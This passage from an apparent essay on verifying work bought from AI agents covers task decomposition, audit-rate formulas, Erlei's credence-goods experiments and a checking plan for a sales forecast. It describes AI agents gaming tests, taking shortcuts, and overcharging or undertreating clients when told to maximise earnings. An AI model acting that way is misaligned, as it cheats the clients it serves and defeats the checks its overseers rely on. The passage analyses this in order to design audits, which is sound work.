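Tomašev and colleagues propose to reduce the need for opinion through *contract-first decomposition*, in which a client delegates a task only once there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the client keeps splitting the task until each part suits an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

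The owner could split the forecast into cleaning the sales data, building the method, producing the workbook and writing the report. A script can compare the cleaned data with the ledger, and another can test the method's accuracy. Splitting the work also makes it easier to see which part went wrong.

However, the combined result can be wrong even when each agent's work passes its own check. Suppose sales in March were 130,000 dollars, including a one-off order of 30,000. The agent that cleans the data removes the order, as instructed, leaving 100,000. The forecasting agent is also instructed to subtract known one-off orders, so it removes the same 30,000 again and bases its forecast on 70,000. Both agents pass their checks, but the forecast is far too low.

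Comparing the final workbook with the ledger would catch this mistake, but only if someone thought to include that check. Other qualities depend on how the parts fit together. The report may be clear and the workbook accurate, yet the report may describe a different method from the one the workbook uses. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar security problem, in which a criminal divides a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks. The risk of a defect also grows with the number of parts. If each of ten parts still has an independent 5 percent chance of a defect after its check, the whole has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one.

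Tomašev and colleagues present decomposition as a design principle but report no experiments on how well it works. Holmstrom and Milgrom would divide a job for a different reason. If one worker does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest, strong rewards for the first set can't draw effort away from the second. The owner could pay one agent according to test results for its work on the data and the method, and pay another a flat fee to examine the assumptions. Some of the work would still be impossible to test, but the tests would no longer distort it. Someone would still have to judge the combined result.

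### How often to audit

Expert review is expensive, so a client may prefer to review a random sample of jobs. Suppose careless work saves the operator *g* dollars. The client audits a share *a* of jobs, an audit detects carelessness with probability *d*, and detection costs the operator *L* dollars. Carelessness then has an expected cost of *adL*. It doesn't pay if this is at least *g*, so the client needs an audit rate of:

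*a* ≥ *g*/(*dL*)

If carelessness saves the operator 200 dollars, an audit detects it 70 percent of the time, and an operator who is caught loses 1,000 dollars (for example, a 600-dollar payment and a 400-dollar bond), the client has to audit 200/700 of the jobs, or about 29 percent, to remove the gain from carelessness.

| Chance that an audit detects carelessness | Operator's loss if caught | Audit rate needed |
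|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,000 dollars | 29% |
| 70% | 600 dollars | 48% |
| 30% | 1,000 dollars | 67% |
| 20% | 1,000 dollars | 100% |
| 20% | 600 dollars | No rate is enough |

Auditors may also wrongly fail careful work. If they do so with probability *f*, the operator risks a penalty whether or not the work was careful, and *d* − *f* replaces *d* in the formula. For the evaluator in section 1, *d* − *f* is 0.65, so the required audit rate is 31 percent. Halving *d* − *f* would double the number of audits the client has to pay for.

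The client should choose which jobs to audit after delivery, so that the operator cannot predict them. The client must also keep auditing after he stops finding problems, since their absence may mean the audits are working.

The formula describes an operator who responds to financial incentives. A language model doesn't pay the fine, and the chance of an audit doesn't directly change what it has already learned to do. The operator can respond by switching to a better model, buying more computing time or checking the work before delivery. The model's behaviour changes only if its instructions mention the audits and it acts on them, or if a developer uses audit results in training.

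In training, the developer can use the same formula with reward points instead of dollars. In the example in section 5, where the developer deducted a point for each shortcut caught, catching about 49 percent of them was enough. If an audit has a 70 percent chance of detecting a shortcut, the developer has to audit about 70 percent of attempts to catch that many.

### What happens when AI systems sell expert work

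Audits and penalties assume that someone can hold the seller responsible. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested how much this matters in a simple market for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge. Each of four clients has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, but only the expert can tell which. The expensive treatment solves either problem and costs the expert 6 points, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only small problems. A client whose problem is solved gains 10 points minus the price. A client who hires nobody keeps 1.6 points.

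Erlei compared three conditions. With no rule, the expert can use the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under *verifiability*, the expert can charge only for the treatment provided, though the client still doesn't know which one was needed. Under *liability*, the expert has to solve the problem. The AI experts ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that is now well out of date.

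When AI systems played both clients and experts, every client hired an expert if experts were liable, and none did otherwise. The table shows the results for human clients, as a percentage of the most the whole market could have earned. The AI experts were told to maximise their own earnings and had no data from earlier markets.

| | No rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 61% | 65% | 84% |
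| AI experts | 37% | 39% | 84% |

Economic theory predicts that verifiability works as well as liability. An expert who earns the same profit on both treatments has no reason to choose the wrong one, and competition should push experts toward prices that make the profits equal. In one version, the AI experts had seen data from human markets and did set such prices. They attracted as many clients as human experts did, but still gave everyone the cheap treatment. Similarly, an agent's log may show the owner that the agent used a quick method, but he may not know whether his forecast needed a careful one.

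Liability made the market efficient, but it didn't ensure clients got a good deal. The figures for this version imply that AI experts kept about 62 percent of total earnings under liability, compared with about 34 percent for human experts, mainly because the AI experts charged more.

In another experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to an AI system and choose its objective. The two most popular choices were to maximise the expert's own earnings and the combined earnings of expert and client. When no other rule applied, showing clients the chosen objective raised the market's efficiency from 52 to 74 percent. The share of clients who chose an expert with a self-interested AI system fell from 53 to 11 percent.

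Disclosure worked partly because clients could rely on it. Erlei controlled the instructions, but an operator in a real market could advertise one objective and use another. The operator would have a reason to do so, because when no other rule applied, experts earned most if their AI systems were self-interested and clients didn't know it. Liability would also be hard to reproduce, because the experiment's rules forced experts to solve every problem, and nobody can guarantee outcomes such as next year's sales. The experiments used one-off deals, so experts had no reputation to protect, and newer models may behave more honestly.

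### When does careful checking pay?

Repeat business gives an agent a reason to check its own work. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market where agents buy answers from AI developers and resell them to users. Checking an answer costs the agent money but makes a false answer less likely, and a user who receives a false answer never comes back. The agent therefore checks only if the value of the user's future business, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of an error, is at least the cost of checking. This condition has the same form as the audit formula, with lost business as the penalty.

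Suppose a check costs the operator 40 dollars and reduces the chance of a defective forecast from 20 to 5 percent. Ignoring discounting, the check pays if the owner's future business is worth at least 267 dollars in profit. Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that users notice every error. If the owner notices only a quarter of them, his future business must be worth at least 1,067 dollars. Repeat business therefore encourages the operator to prevent mainly the defects a client can see.

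In the model, agents don't check anything if they expect no future business. Competition can't push the price down to cost, because an agent that earns nothing from a client loses nothing when the client leaves. Agents check more when errors are expensive for a larger share of users, so the model predicts more checking and higher prices in fields such as law and medicine. In the paper's numerical example, agents buy a cheap AI model and check it more when errors are expensive for less than about 26 percent of users. Above that share, they buy a more accurate AI model.

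*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) considers how users choose between relying on an AI system and checking its work, and how they change strategy as they learn how often it fails them. Hila argues that choices that are sensible for each user can still lead to a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone would be better off if they all behaved differently. For example, suppose ten businesses use the same agent. A careful check costs the business that does it 100 dollars, but it makes the operator more careful, which is worth 30 dollars to each of the ten. No business will pay 100 dollars to gain 30, but if all ten did, each would gain 300 dollars for the 100 it spent. Hila proposes shared norms and institutional rules to solve this. A marketplace could apply the idea by charging every client a small fee to fund random audits.

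### A checking plan for the forecast

Suppose the owner now orders a 600-dollar forecast from the same agent every month. He could check each one in four steps, starting with the cheapest so that the accountant doesn't spend time on a file that won't open. The costs in the table are invented but plausible.

| Step | Average cost per job | Gaming it stops | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
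| Mechanical checks | 8 dollars | Missing parts, wrong totals, typed-in numbers where formulas belong | Invented details that add up to the right total |
| Hidden months | 25 dollars | Fitting the method to the test months, storing the answers | Repeated attempts, finding the figures elsewhere, bad assumptions that don't affect those months |
| Blind expert review of 29 percent of jobs | 43 dollars | Bad assumptions, misleading explanations | Defects the expert misses, bribery |
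| 90-day dispute window | 22 dollars | Defects that appear early | Defects that appear late, false complaints by the owner |

The *mechanical checks* are a script that costs about 100 dollars to write, spread over twelve jobs. It confirms that the file opens, compares the totals with the ledger and changes an input to see whether the forecast changes. The owner keeps the script and the original ledger where the agent can't edit them.

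For the *hidden months*, the owner withholds the latest four months of sales and tests the method on them. This would probably catch the fitted forecast from section 6, which was accurate only for the months the agent built it from. The agent gets only one attempt, which makes a lucky pass less likely. If it passes, the owner enters the withheld sales in the workbook so the final forecast uses the latest data. He must also decide in advance how to treat exceptional orders, or he may reject a sound method.

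The accountant charges 150 dollars for a *blind expert review*. After each delivery, the owner draws one of seven cards, two of which are marked, and sends her the workbook if his card is marked. She doesn't know who made the workbook, and she reads the agent's report only after examining it. Sometimes the owner sends her a workbook with a planted defect to see whether she finds it.

Finally, the owner spends ten minutes reading the work and has 90 days to dispute it. He holds back 400 dollars of the payment during that period, which costs the operator about 12 dollars at 12 percent annual interest. The operator will presumably add this to its price. The contract should limit disputes to faults that existed at delivery, such as a made-up figure. Otherwise the agent would bear the risk of a bad sales season, and the owner could use any disappointing month as an excuse not to pay.

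The four steps cost 98 dollars per job, or about 16 percent of the price. The first two also reduce the number of audits needed, but only for carelessness that they can detect. If the hidden months catch a kind of carelessness 10 percent of the time, with the same 1,000-dollar loss, auditing 16 percent of the remaining jobs is enough to deter it. If they catch it at least 20 percent of the time, the owner needs no audits for it. Carelessness about assumptions that don't affect the hidden months still requires auditing the full 29 percent. If the owner audits less because the test results look good, the operator can save money by being careless about those assumptions.

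Auditing a sample mainly deters careless operators and doesn't catch many defects. Suppose 20 of 100 forecasts are defective, and the mechanical checks and hidden months catch 11 of them. The accountant sees 29 percent of the other nine and finds 70 percent of the defects she sees, so she catches about two and the remaining seven reach the owner. If an operator was cutting corners, the threat of an audit may reduce future defects, but it doesn't prevent a model's unintentional errors. Before placing an unusually large stock order, the owner should have that month's forecast reviewed whatever card he draws.

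### When checking costs more than the work

One objection is that thorough checking defeats the purpose of using an agent. If the accountant had to rebuild the forecast to check it, she might charge more than 600 dollars, and the owner would in effect be buying a second forecast.

However, the right amount of checking depends more on the harm a bad forecast could do than on the price of the job. The next table continues the example by adding the price, the cost of checking and the average loss from defective forecasts that are accepted. It assumes that a human professional would charge 2,000 dollars and that 3 percent of his forecasts would be defective. It leaves out disputes, false rejections and the cost of replacing refused work.

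| | A bad forecast costs 1,000 dollars | 5,000 dollars | 50,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 29 percent of forecasts reviewed | 780 | 1,110 | 4,830 |
| Agent, every forecast reviewed | 840 | 970 | 2,440 |
| Professional, no review | 2,030 | 2,150 | 3,500 |

Reviewing every forecast becomes cheaper than reviewing a sample when a bad forecast costs more than about 2,100 dollars. If a bad forecast costs 50,000 dollars, the agent is more expensive than the professional when the owner reviews only a sample, but cheaper when he reviews everything. The result would change if the review cost much more or caught far fewer bad forecasts. Tomašev and colleagues expect that the cost of assurance will make people cheaper than agents for some high-stakes work.

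Checking more work doesn't always catch more carelessness. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them out of habit. If the accountant checked 60 percent of the workbooks but her detection rate fell from 70 to 30 percent, she would catch carelessness in only 18 percent of jobs, down from 20 percent when she checked fewer workbooks carefully.

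Tomašev and colleagues describe a level of complexity below which negotiating, writing a contract and verifying the result cost more than the task is worth. If the owner wants a 20-dollar chart for a staff meeting, he should just look at it. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that in a competitive market agents will skip expensive checks to keep their prices down, and that poorer clients will have to accept unverified work. They therefore recommend compulsory minimum checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data.
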